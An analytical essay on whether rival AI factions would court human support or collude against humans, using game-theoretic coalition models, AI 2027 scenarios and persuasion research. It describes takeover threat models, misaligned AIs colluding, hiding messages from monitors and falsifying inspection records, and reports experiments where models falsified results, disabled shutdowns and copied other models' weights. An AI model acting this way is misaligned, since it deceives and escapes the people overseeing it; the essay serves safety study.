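In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in detail how governments could stop needing consent without any AI revolt. They argue that states serve their citizens partly because citizens have explicit control, such as voting, and partly because states depend on citizens to work, pay taxes, fight and staff government offices. They think this dependence may matter more, though people rarely notice it because no state has ever been without it. A government that needs educated workers builds schools, and one that needs willing soldiers extends political rights. They believe such pressures helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within two generations.

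If AI systems do the work, earn the profits and guard the buildings, those in power no longer depend on the public for these things. Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes and can use it to keep the elite and the army loyal while ignoring everybody else. Suppose a state collects 100 units of revenue, 80 of them from taxes on people's work. A tax strike by half the workers costs it 40 percent of its income. If AI profits raise total revenue to 500 while workers still pay 80, the same strike costs it 8 percent.

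Norway doesn't fit this argument well. It has earned a great deal from oil since the 1970s and remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, and its oil industry still needed Norwegian workers, police and civil servants. The example suggests that good institutions can survive when a state comes to depend less on taxes, but it doesn't show what would happen if a state didn't depend on its citizens for anything.

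Applied to an AI faction, the list of needs looks like this.

| What a human ruler needs | What a refusal does | What an AI faction could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | Permits, payments and records stop | Copies of its own models |
| Taxpayers | The treasury empties | Income from its own businesses |
| Soldiers and police | Orders to shoot have no effect | Drones and robots |
| Workers | Factories and ports close | Software for office work, robots for the rest |
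| Everyday compliance | Enforcement becomes too expensive | Surveillance of every person |

Humans would probably lose the leverage in the first row soonest, because most official work happens on computers. Soldiers and workers would take longer to replace, because few humanoid robots do useful work today. Automated surveillance is nearer than either. The Stasi had one employee for every 180 people, but a faction could assign a separate copy of a model to each resident of a country if it had enough processors.

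A faction might also want much less than a human ruler does. If its aim is to acquire chips and electricity, it needs the consent of the people who run the fabs and power stations. The general public's support matters only to the extent that the public can influence those people or block access to the sites.

### Soldiers who cannot refuse

Coups and violent crackdowns on protest both require soldiers willing to carry them out. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove that requirement. It describes human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. Military AI that obeyed one person would not have that reluctance, and AI workers could replace strikers.

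This could matter even if the army were only partly automated. Suppose a ruler needs 60 percent of the army's strength to hold the capital, and half of the human soldiers would refuse to fire on a crowd. With an all-human army, the ruler has only 50 percent and loses the capital. If obedient machines supply 20 percent of the army's strength, the ruler has that plus half of the remaining 80 percent, which is exactly enough. At 60 percent automation, the ruler can hold the capital even if every human soldier refuses. The required strength could be lower still, since Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening.

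Forethought is mainly concerned with human plotters, such as a head of state or the chief executive of an AI company, but it also considers leaders who unknowingly use a misaligned AI. Their coup might succeed until the AI took power for itself. An AI faction could also hack into an army's autonomous weapons. Human soldiers cannot be hacked this way, so each step toward automating an army reduces the consent that both human plotters and AI factions would need.

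Machines could also be built to refuse. Forethought recommends training military AI to reject orders to stage a coup, buying it from several suppliers, and preventing any one person from commanding enough of it to seize power. Militaries may resist because they want weapons that obey the commander. Buying from several suppliers could also divide an army between rival factions. If faction A's models controlled half of the army's drones and faction B's controlled the other half, A could not count on the whole army. Part of the army could again refuse orders, but B would control that refusal, and people would benefit only while B's interests matched theirs.

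### Producing consent instead of buying it

Even a faction that needs public support may not have to make concessions for it, if it can persuade people to support it. The largest test of AI persuasion is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). Its three experiments involved 76,977 people in the United Kingdom and 19 language models, which argued about 707 political issues. The researchers compared participants' opinions with those of people whom no model had tried to persuade, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

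Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and instructing it how to argue made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point on a 100-point scale. When the researchers combined the most effective methods, a conversation moved opinions by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 among people who had initially disagreed. Among the participants who were checked again a month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the initial effect remained. If the effect of the combined methods faded at the same rate, about 6 of the 16 points would remain.

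The AI models persuaded mainly by supplying many facts and figures, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate, which Beckwith calls a trade-off in *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots*. A faction that wanted support quickly would therefore have some reason to lie, but if it hoped to rule the same people for years, it would risk being found out.

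A companion study in *Nature* looked at candidates instead of issues. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that more than 2,000 participants talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favored either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward Trump. Effects were around 10 points in Canada and Poland, where voters had probably seen less campaigning about the candidates.

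Persuasion limits what a faction would concede to win people's consent. Suppose a faction wants the support of 50 million adults, and a ten-minute conversation costs it ten cents in computing. Talking to each of them once would cost $5 million, and talking to each of them weekly for a year would cost $260 million. A concession worth $100 to each person would cost $5 billion, so the faction would make it only if persuasion had failed.

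These results are less favorable to a faction than they sound. The people in the experiments had agreed to take part, whereas a faction would have to find millions of people willing to listen to it week after week. The researchers measured opinions, and a soldier whose opinion shifts a few points toward a faction may still refuse to shoot for it. Most important for a contest between factions, nobody in the experiments was arguing back. If both factions had equal access to the public, their efforts would partly cancel out.

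The larger faction would not necessarily be better at persuading the public. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) quotes Kobi Hackenburg as saying that very small, widely available models can be as persuasive as the largest commercial ones after suitable training. The advantage would then go to whichever faction could reach more people. For now, human companies and regulators decide which models appear in popular apps, so they could offer a faction access to the public, though not the public's consent.

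### Attachment and distrust

Some people already defend particular AI systems. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a friend or a confidant, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite a renewed campaign to keep it. By then, the company said, only 0.1 percent of users chose it on a given day.

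The campaign delayed GPT-4o's withdrawal by about six months, although the model was not organizing its supporters. Kulveit and colleagues expect such bonds to spread, because AI can offer unlimited patience and affection, and most people get too little of either from other people. An AI faction whose members had millions of devoted users would be harder to shut down, since the operator would also face opposition from those users.

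A tenth of a percent is too small a minority to make anyone a legitimate ruler. But ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so it could still mean several hundred thousand people, many more than the few thousand workers Cotra thought an AI population might eventually need. A small group of devoted people could therefore be more useful to a faction than mild approval from many, as long as they did what it asked.

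In June 2025, half of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Politicians seem to have noticed this wariness, judging by the state laws that deny AI legal personhood. But we can't infer from general wariness about AI how people would choose between two AI factions, and if they disliked both equally, their dislike would favor neither.

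### When legitimacy would sway a contest

Consent affects the balance between two factions only through people who do something for them. Suppose faction A has a strength of 450 and B has 400, and let *h* be the share of A's strength that depends on people such as soldiers, officials and grid operators. If a fraction *r* of those people refuse to serve A, while B's people stay loyal, A's strength falls to 450 × (1 − *hr*). B wins if *hr* exceeds a ninth, or about 11 percent, which is the same loss of strength that would defeat A if humans withheld any other input from it alone.

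| Share of A's strength that depends on people | Share of them who must refuse |
|---|---|
| 67% | 17% |
| 33% | 33% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 12% | 93% |
| 5% | Not enough even if all refuse |

These figures stay the same if both factions grow equally, but automation lowers *h* and so raises the share of humans who must refuse. Refusing both factions equally would leave A ahead, so humans would have to openly favor one.

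The refusals in the table are large compared with the 1.3 percent of the population who joined the average recent campaign at its peak. But a smaller refusal can also be effective if the people refusing do critical work. In February 2020, striking hospital workers in Hong Kong pushed the government into closing all but three of its border checkpoints with mainland China. Similarly, a faction that depended on the operators of a power grid would care a great deal about what they thought of it, even though they are a much smaller group than a nation's citizens.

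Organizing a refusal takes time. Omar al-Bashir was overthrown in April 2019, about four months after protests against him spread across Sudan, and a contest between AI factions might be over sooner than that. Organizing also requires communication, which a faction could monitor. Chenoweth and colleagues advise movements to own their AI tools where they can and to assume that someone is spying on them. An organizer who used B's models to plan a strike against A might get excellent advice, but would be relying on B to stop advising the strikers when their interests diverged from its own.

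Legitimacy would probably matter most while both factions still govern through human institutions and neither has had time to replace them. But during that period, the public might not know it was obeying a faction. Kulveit and colleagues describe governments in which politicians formally make the decisions but depend on AI to advise them, draft the laws and carry them out. If faction A supplied the advice, people would go on obeying an elected president, and A would benefit from consent they had never given it. They could withdraw that consent only after learning where the decisions came from. Faction B would have a strong incentive to tell them, but also to make the same claim if it were false.

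## Why rival AIs might settle with each other instead

Faction A values human support mainly because faction B might otherwise win. If A and B made peace, neither would need human soldiers or chips to beat the other, and together they could take whatever humans had. Misaligned AIs would have no loyalty to one another, as people who hope to play them off against each other point out, but they could still settle if each expected to gain more from a settlement than from a war and had some reason to believe the other would keep to it.

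### Predicting each other

Suppose developers run two misaligned AIs under supervision and reward each for exposing the other. Both would do best by keeping quiet until they could take over together, but each would be tempted to inform. They might solve this problem without communicating. Because there are fewer ways to reason well than badly, AIs that keep improving might come to think more and more alike. Each could then predict the other from its own decisions, as a person could predict an identical copy. An AI that decided to conspire could conclude that the other had decided the same, and neither could gain by planning to cheat, because the other would be planning it too. Humans could not take part in this kind of cooperation because they cannot work through an AI's reasoning in their heads.

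An imperfect prediction can be enough. In the earlier game between humans and AIs, each side gets 3,000 if both cooperate and 1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. With the same payoffs here, if an AI thinks its rival will make the same choice as itself with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 3,000*p* for keeping quiet and 1,000*p* + 5,000(1 − *p*) for informing. Keeping quiet is better when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 percent.

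This works only if the AI treats its own choice as evidence of what its rival will do. An AI that regards the rival's choice as already fixed would inform no matter how alike the two were, because informing leads to a better outcome for it whatever the rival does. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about which way of deciding is rational, and greater intelligence might not settle the question.

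Factions that reason alike may be able to reach a simple agreement without communicating, but not a detailed one. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, describes researchers who isolate copies of a suspect model and question them separately. The copies all give the same excuse, that their work is too complicated for humans to understand, but they contradict each other when the questions become specific. Without talking, two factions could perhaps agree not to inform on each other, but they would probably need to discuss how to divide up factories and power stations.

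### Checking each other's code

AIs could also inspect each other instead of relying on prediction. Nobody can currently read a model's goals from its weights, but AIs that had solved the alignment problem for themselves might be able to write down their goals precisely and let others check them. They could then build a successor whose goal was a weighted sum of theirs, with more weight on the stronger party's goals, and give it control of everything they had. After that, they would not have to trust each other. Humans could not easily join, because they cannot yet state their own values precisely or verify that an AI has them. Any of the AIs could give humans the solution, but the AIs would then have to share with one more party.

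Even AIs may find it hard to verify each other's goals, since a faction could show its rival a harmless model and run a different one. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up to *AI 2027*, the US government has two AIs test each other for a week. The aligned AI becomes confident that the other is misaligned, but the misaligned AI has altered its records and casts enough doubt on its accuser that the human experts cannot be sure. If inspection worked like this, the AIs would learn more from it than the people watching, which would favor a settlement between the AIs.

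A party could also sabotage the successor while helping to build it, so that it secretly favored one side. Or the successor might be misaligned with both of its makers. Gatlen, in *AI 2027 response*, argues that AIs may fear that their own direct successors will be misaligned, much as humans do. An AI that had not solved alignment would be risking everything on a system it didn't understand.

Handing over power is dangerous too, because a side that waits until its rival has disarmed can win. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that both sides gradually replace their chips with new ones that can run only the joint successor. Suppose each side has 100 units of computing power and has replaced 30 percent of its chips. A side that broke the agreement would have 70 units, against its rival's 100 and the 30 of its own that now run only the joint successor. But if it had secretly kept another 40 units,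 it would be stronger than its opponents until both sides had replaced a fifth of their chips.

The deal would also require new chips, and producing enough of them takes nearly a year in AI Futures Project's scenario. For the first few months, governments enforce the deal by switching off about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power. Humans who controlled the chip factories could refuse to make the chips, but they would have to know what the chips were for. In the scenario, most of them think they are enforcing an arms control treaty.

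### Negotiating faster than the weaker party

Rivals have often combined against a weaker party without any of this technology. Colonial powers that hated each other still divided territory between themselves. A general explanation is that strong parties can communicate with each other faster and more often than they do with weak parties, or than weak parties do among themselves.

Suppose two hostile industrial nations both want a tribe's land. A shrewd member of the tribe offers to lead one nation's forces into a trap if the other nation will protect the tribe. But the nations' envoys meet constantly and understand each other's hints, while their conversations with the tribe are slow and full of misunderstandings. Both nations soon work out what the tribe is doing. The nation that received the offer mentions it to gain an advantage in other talks, and its rival, now warned, makes a better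 offer. The two nations then divide the land.

AIs might have a similar advantage even under supervision, for example if they could hide messages in ordinary text. People could assign another AI to look for such messages, but the messages might persuade it to join the conspiracy.

The rival can make a better offer because war destroys part of the prize. In the contest where A has a strength of 45, B has 40, humans have 15 and *m* = 10, suppose the prize is worth 100 and a war would destroy a fifth of it. Alone, B would win 24 percent of the time, so it could expect about 19 from a war. If humans helped B in return for a tenth of its winnings, B's chance would rise to 88 percent and it could expect about 63, while A could expect about 9. A could then offer B 70 to make peace and keep 30, which would leave both better off than a war would. Humans would get nothing, even though their offer had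 more than tripled the least B would accept.

Humans could then make an offer to A, which would win 98 percent of the time with their help. Together they could expect about 79, so both could do better than under the settlement. A settlement that leaves humans out is safe only if A and B each get at least what they could win together with humans. Here those amounts are 79 for A and 71 for B, which add up to more than the whole prize, so humans could upset any such settlement. They lose that power as the AIs grow.

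| Strengths of A, B and humans | A wins with human help | B wins with human help | Share of the prize war must destroy for a safe settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 40, 15 | 98% | 88% | 46% |
| 450, 400, 15 | 82% | 31% | 11% |
| 4,500, 4,000, 15 | 77% | 24% | 1% |

In the first row, speed could decide the outcome, because A and B might reach a binding settlement before humans could make another offer. In the last row, A and B could settle safely even if humans had unlimited time to bid. These figures assume that every party believes the others' promises, which favors humans.

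### The partitions of Poland

Rivals can settle by taking land from a weaker neighbor, as Russia, Austria and Prussia did with Poland. Russia's victories over the Ottoman Empire after 1768 alarmed Austria, and Russia and Austria came close to war. Frederick II of Prussia promoted a solution in which all three powers took Polish land. Poland lost almost a third of its territory under the treaties of 1772, and its neighbors preserved the balance of power between them.

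Poland then tried to use their rivalry by making a defensive alliance with Prussia against Russia in 1790. Prussia wanted the cities of Danzig and Thorn, which the Poles refused to give up. When Russia invaded in 1792, Prussia declined to help, and in 1793 it joined Russia in a second partition that gave it both cities and much more. Russia could offer Prussia more Polish land than the Poles were willing to give up for their own defense. In 1795 the three neighbors took the rest, and Poland disappeared as a state until 1918.

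The partitioning powers did not trust one another. Each kept its army and took enough land to preserve the balance of power, so none needed a joint successor to enforce the agreement. But rivals sometimes settle by leaving a weaker country in place. In 1896 Britain and France agreed to respect the independence of central Siam, now Thailand, which separated their colonies. Siam still lost outlying territory to both. Humans might survive similarly if each AI faction wanted a buffer more than their land.

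### The two endings of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine a race between two fictional companies, OpenBrain in America and DeepCent in China. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing, and both countries' most advanced AIs are secretly misaligned. In 2028 the American AI, Agent-5, and its Chinese counterpart agree to support each other against humans. Each tells its own military that the other country is building terrible weapons, and each government responds by giving its AI more factories, robots and weapons. In 2029 the AIs propose a peace deal in which both countries will replace them with a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, which the public believes will look after Americans and Chinese alike.

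In fact Consensus-1 serves the goals of the two AIs. Each has given up its chance of winning outright so that Consensus-1 will partly pursue its goals. Humans build the factories, sign the treaty and install the new chips. Because their governments do not know that either AI is misaligned, humans never offer either one anything for betraying the other, and in 2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone.

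In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down and builds an AI, Safer-4, that is loyal to a committee of officials and executives. DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, remains misaligned. In July 2028 it secretly admits this to Safer-4 and offers to betray China. Safer-4 gets the rights to most of the resources in space because its side is stronger, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 will also let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few percent more of those resources. A public peace treaty hides the bargain, and Consensus-1 enforces both. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells its government only about the public treaty. Around 2030, Chinese AI systems sabotage the suppression of pro-democracy protests, and a bloodless, drone-assisted coup leads to elections.

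American leaders do well in this ending because the stronger AI is on their side, so they don't need to act as a swing ally. China's leaders command an army and a huge economy, but DeepCent-2 cares about little except a share of space, which Safer-4 can offer. Like Prussia, DeepCent-2 does better by settling with its ally's enemy.

In AI Futures Project's follow-up, two misaligned AIs ally against an aligned one, Elara-3, which the United States controls. The misaligned pair cooperate at first because neither can seize power alone. They estimate only a 10 percent chance of taking over, but they can threaten enormous destruction. Elara-3 would probably win a war but wants to avoid the deaths, so it accepts a deal in which humans keep Earth and get a quarter of space, and the pair get the other three-quarters. Consensus-1 again enforces the bargain. The lead author first tried an ending without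 Consensus-1, then one in which it upheld the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. The author could not tell whether the resemblance to *AI 2027* showed a lack of imagination or something real. Members of one group wrote all three endings, so their agreement is weak evidence that real AIs would settle this way.

### Why an AI might choose a human group

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, doubts in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the misaligned AI in that scenario would find it so easy to kill everyone. He expects other people to have powerful AI too and to use it for defense, especially if different local authorities run their own security. In the comments under Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), the researcher Lukas Finnveden objected that these separate AIs might all be misaligned, and might then overthrow humanity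 together and divide the spoils.

Tom Davidson of Forethought asked why rival AIs would collude with each other "rather than with some human group". A single faction that sided with humans could expose all the others, and humans could make their offers openly. Davidson added that humans have legal institutions to back their promises, while AIs planning a takeover would be lying and breaking the law, which gives other AIs little reason to trust them. He compared these AIs to revolutionaries, who often turn on each other after they win.

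Finnveden favored offering AIs deals but doubted that this would reliably prevent a takeover. AIs would probably find a way to communicate. Humans would be unlikely to make a believable offer of a large share of all future resources, and Finnveden put the chance below 50 percent even if the offer would save them. Once AIs became capable enough, humans could no longer judge which faction was telling the truth. AIs might make mistakes at first, but developers would keep making them smarter until the mistakes stopped. AIs also need not rely on promises if they can arrange for each to keep some power after the takeover, as Poland's neighbors did.

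Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually be competent enough to make useful deals with each other, and that humans might well not be. But an AI that cared little about extra resources would not need a large share, and a few people could pay it without all of humanity agreeing. Finnveden replied that without a government's support, a few people would struggle to give an AI lasting legal rights or any power to punish humans who broke the deal. A large bitcoin wallet might satisfy an AI with modest wants.

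Another commenter, GideonF, suggested that one of three misaligned AIs might prefer 80 percent of the future, in a deal with humans, to a third of it in a deal with its rivals. If a war destroyed nothing, that would be a good gamble for an AI with more than about a 42 percent chance of winning with human help. Thane Ruthenis answered that people could neither verify nor enforce such a deal, and that any tools the AI gave them to do so would be defective. This objection gives humans a reason to doubt they would receive their share, but it does not show that an AI would refuse their help, since an AI that intended to cheat would be glad to accept it.

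### How AI models treat each other today

In experiments, some AI models have protected other models without being told to. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave a model a routine task, such as grading another model or managing its files, that would get the other model shut down if done properly. According to *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, all eight models tested sometimes protected the other one by falsifying results, disabling the shutdown or copying its weights elsewhere. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with in 99.7 percent of trials. Gemini 3 Pro copied another model's weights in up to 97 percent of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused the task, arguing that the other model deserved an appeal.

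The models also protected others that had been uncooperative, though less often, which is the finding closest to a settlement between rivals. But the models had nothing of their own at stake, whereas a faction that settled would have to give up part of a prize. The researchers do not know why the models behaved this way. They may have been role-playing. The fictional company in the tests was called OpenBrain, as in *AI 2027*, so some models may have been continuing a familiar kind of story. The researchers also had not tested whether models would do as much to save a human employee's job, so the results do not show that models prefer AIs to people.

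Other studies find that models' loyalty depends heavily on circumstances. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested fifteen models and found that they favored their own group because they had seen its members favor each other. The favoritism nearly vanished when the group treated everybody equally, and it reversed when the group favored the other side. Offering payment did not persuade models to leave an established group, although a simple invitation persuaded some of the weaker models. This would be discouraging for humans hoping to buy a faction's members one at a time.

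*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that a model's in-group favoritism was strongest when the majority view came from other AIs, but that the model did not discount the views of human majorities. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), 65.6 percent of the time, models chose the candidate or technology linked to the model they believed themselves to be. This suggests rivalry between models more than solidarity among AIs.

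Whether two factions would keep a bargain might also depend on who trained them. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds that Anthropic's most advanced models usually cooperated even in the last round of a game, when a selfish player gains nothing by it. Humans typically do so only 10 to 20 percent of the time. The models' written reasoning referred to fairness and mutual benefit, and the paper suggests that training made cooperation a goal in itself. Models from other companies, and other generations of Anthropic's models, behaved differently. A faction whose members valued fairness might be easier for its rival to trust, but it might also be less willing to cheat humans.

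In Anthropic's tests, pricing agents colluded at their customers' expense. This came closer to the feared outcome, but the customers had no way to offer any of the agents a better deal.

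## What happens to the human ally after one side wins

Suppose the two AI factions fight instead of settling, and the side that humans join wins. That side promised humans a share of the winnings in return for their help, which it no longer needs. If faction A has strength 45, its rival 40 and humans 15, and the contest is decisive (*m* = 10), A would promise humans up to 88 percent of its winnings. Humans should believe that promise only to the extent that A would still have reason to keep it after winning.

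### Why a winner's promise is hard to believe

A *commitment problem* exists when a party that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise to keep its terms once it is. Political scientists use the idea to explain wars. Fighting destroys things, so two rivals could always do better by dividing the prize in line with their chances of winning. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) uses the example of two gunslingers to explain why they may fight anyway. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise of peace. Repeated dealings let traders punish a cheat, but they don't help here because a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate.

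Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how much a party of growing strength can credibly promise. It will never accept less than it could get by fighting. Suppose A has defeated B, would beat humans with probability *w*, and would destroy a fraction *d* of all output by fighting them. A can then expect *w*(1 − *d*) from a war, so the most it can credibly leave humans is

1 − *w*(1 − *d*).

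| Strengths of A and humans after B's defeat | Output a war would destroy | Most A can credibly leave humans, *m* = 1 | Most A can credibly leave humans, *m* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 15 | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| 450, 15 | 20% | 23% | 20% |
| 450, 15 | 2% | 5% | 2% |

When *m* is 10, humans have almost no chance of winning, and the credible share equals the damage they could do. A might promise 88 percent, but humans could rely on only 20 percent. The table also assumes that A gains no strength from its victory. If A took over B's machines, it would have 85 units to the humans' 15, and the 40 percent in the first row would fall to 32 percent.

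A could also offer whatever it can hand over before it wins, since nobody would have to trust it to keep a promise afterward. But if most of the value of winning comes from later growth, even everything A has now may be only a small part of that value.

Powell describes another reason for fighting, which is that deterring an attack forever can take more resources than removing the attacker. This applies even to a winner that wants nothing humans have. Suppose guarding against human sabotage takes one unit of A's output a year, and A discounts the future by 5 percent a year. Guarding forever is then equivalent to giving up about 20 units today, so A would do better to disable humans if that took fewer units. Weapons that let humans do more damage if A betrays them also increase what A must spend on guarding if it leaves them alone.

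### Ruling coalitions

The human ally's position is hard to judge by looking only at the human and A, because whether B survives changes what A can do. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) models a group whose members each have a fixed amount of power. Any coalition with more than half of the power can eliminate everyone else, and the survivors divide the prize in proportion to their power. They cannot make binding promises to divide it differently or to spare one another later.

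To rule, a coalition must meet two conditions. The *power constraint* requires it to have more than half of the group's total power. The *enforcement constraint* requires it to be stable once it rules, meaning that no part of it could eliminate the rest and then be stable itself. If several coalitions meet both conditions, the one with the least total power forms, because each of its members gets a larger share.

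Under simple majority rule, a coalition of two is unstable unless its members are equally strong, since the stronger one has a majority of the pair's combined power. A coalition of three can be stable if no member is stronger than the other two together. Any two could eliminate the third, but the stronger of them would then eliminate the weaker, so the weaker refuses.

In the paper's main example, four people have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The person with 10 cannot beat the other three, who have 12 combined, but can beat any two of them. Anyone who helped that person eliminate a third would therefore not survive for long. The three weaker people are safe with each other, because the strongest of them has 5 and the other two have 7 combined. They eliminate the person with 10. The person with 3 then gets a quarter of the prize, compared with about 14 percent if all four had shared it.

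Being weak isn't always an advantage. If four members have powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the only stable group of three is 4, 7 and 10, and it eliminates the weakest member.

### Humans between A and B

Applied to strengths of 45, 40 and 15, the model gives a bleak account of every alliance.

| Alliance | First result | Second result |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and A | They defeat B, 60 to 40 | A removes humans, 45 to 15 |
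| Humans and B | They defeat A, 55 to 45 | B removes humans, 40 to 15 |
| A and B | They remove humans, 85 to 15 | A defeats B, 45 to 40 |

Humans should refuse both offers, and B should refuse to join A. All three parties then survive, and humans keep their 15 percent. Humans can decide which faction wins, but they stay safe only if they don't help either one win. Their safety also depends on B, because only B's fear that A would eliminate it next keeps the two factions from allying against humans.

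A third AI faction could help humans or lead to their elimination, depending on their relative strength. Suppose faction C has a strength of 35. The stable majority with the least power is now B, C and humans, with 90 units, and it eliminates A. Humans are included because they and C together have 50 units, enough to outweigh B's 40, and because they are small enough to leave B and C a large share. If the three factions grow tenfold and humans do not, B's 400 units exceed the 365 held by C and humans, so that coalition is no longer stable. A coalition of the three AI factions is stable, and it eliminates humans.

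A stronger defense does not necessarily protect the weakest party either. Acemoglu and colleagues find that requiring a larger majority can stabilize small coalitions that would otherwise collapse. Suppose a side needs more than 60 percent of the combined strength to eliminate its opponent. A has only 53 percent of the combined strength of A and B, so B no longer has to fear A. Together they have 85 percent of the total strength, so they can eliminate humans and then coexist.

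### When the outcome is uncertain

In this model the stronger side always wins. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) replaces that rule with the contest formula, in which a higher exponent *m* makes the stronger side more likely to win. One party can also attack another without first finding an ally, and the third can then join either side or stay out. Unless *m* is exactly 1, a partnership of two still breaks up, so any fighting eventually leaves a single winner. Peace among three parties is stable only for some middle values of *m*, and only if their strengths differ substantially.

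With strengths of 45, 40 and 15, someone gains by attacking whenever *m* is above 1. For each range of *m*, the table compares one profitable attack with what the attackers would keep in peace.

| *m* | Attack | What humans do | What the attackers can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to about 3.4 | A and B attack humans | Defend themselves | At *m* = 2, A gets 54% instead of 45%, and B 43% instead of 40% |
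| About 3.4 to 4.8 | A attacks B | Stay out | At *m* = 4, A gets 61% instead of 45% |
| Above about 4.8 | B attacks A | Join B | At *m* = 10, B gets 88% instead of 40% |

In the first range, B knows that A will turn on it but has a good enough chance of winning that fight. In the last range, B forces the humans to act. They would have preferred peace, but once the war has begun, helping B gives them a slightly better chance than waiting to face whichever faction wins. That chance is still only about 1 in 20,000 when *m* is 10.

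Polborn and Polborn leave out the destruction that war causes. If the fighting destroyed a fifth of the prize, A and B would no longer gain from the joint attack in the first row, but the other two attacks would still benefit the attackers. Humans would therefore be safer if weapons were destructive, provided that neither faction expected a quick victory.

Polborn and Polborn cite Rome's Second Triumvirate as a historical parallel. Mark Antony and Octavian were about equally powerful, and Lepidus was much weaker. Octavian moved against Lepidus in 36 BC while Antony stood aside, and later defeated Antony. Stalin also rose by discarding allies. He joined Kamenev and Zinoviev against Trotsky, then joined Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky against Kamenev and Zinoviev, and finally turned on Bukharin's group. Polborn and Polborn chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases show that the pattern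 occurs but not how often.

### How the ally becomes the prize

The three-way standoff can end without anyone making a mistake, for example if A becomes stronger than the other two combined. If both factions' strength grows by 40 percent a year while the humans' strength stays at 15, A's lead over B reaches 15 in a little over three years. A can then beat B and the humans combined, so it needs neither an ally nor anyone's neutrality.

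B and the humans could see this coming and attack first. Powell shows that a declining side prefers war now to a worse bargain later if its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by a large enough amount, Δ. For parties that care about the future almost as much as the present, war follows if

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If war destroys a fifth of the prize, a rise of more than 25 percentage points in A's chance of winning is enough to give B and the humans good reason to fight beforehand. With *m* = 10, tenfold growth of both factions raises A's chance against them from 12 to 69 percent. A single leap of that size would be enough. If the same growth were spread over many rounds of bargaining, A's chance could rise by less than 25 points each time, and B and the humans would concede a little in every round instead of fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum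 LessWrong, applies similar reasoning to countries and argues that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one of them develops superintelligence.

B would want to attack early, while its odds were better. Humans have less reason to, because B could remove them after winning with their help, just as A could if they waited. Unless B gives them something valuable in advance, they would do best to wait until the last moment when B could still win with their support.

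The standoff also ends if A and B can make binding commitments to each other, for example by building a joint successor. B refused to join A only because A would have turned on it next. With that danger gone, the two factions can remove humans and divide their 15 units in proportion to strength, which raises A's share from 45 to 53 percent and B's from 40 to 47. Humans would have no counteroffer, because neither faction could trust a human promise as much as its rival's, and neither would have reason to expect its own future treatment of humans to satisfy them.

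### States that others need

A more hopeful model comes from international politics. In *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) assume that each state tries to increase its stock of a resource it can also fight with, and that no outside authority enforces agreements. They find that a balance of power can still preserve every state's independence, though they describe this world as an abstract one, like the frictionless planes used to teach physics.

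In this research, a state is *essential* if some winning coalition would lose without it. Other states can absorb an inessential one without risk, because nobody will ever need its help. With strengths of 45, 40 and 15, all three parties are essential. At 450, 400 and 15, B and the humans are inessential, and their power indices fall to zero at the same point.

Unlike the model of ruling coalitions, Niou and Ordeshook also let states hand resources to each other and divide what they capture. According to Polborn and Polborn, an arrangement in their model is stable only if one state holds exactly half of all resources. Humans could use this to protect themselves. If they gave A 5 of their 15 units, A would have 50, B 40 and humans 10. B and the humans together would match A, so neither side could beat the other. B would also refuse any joint attack on humans that left A with more than half,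 and A would gain nothing from an attack that left it with half or less.

Dividing captured resources can even make an alliance of two safe. If humans start with 15 units, A with 45 and B with 40, humans could help A defeat B and take 35 of B's units, leaving A the other 5. Humans and A would then have 50 units each, so neither could overpower the other, and A would still have gained 5. But humans would need working control of their 35 units before A could use them. If the captured machines run A's software, A would still control them.

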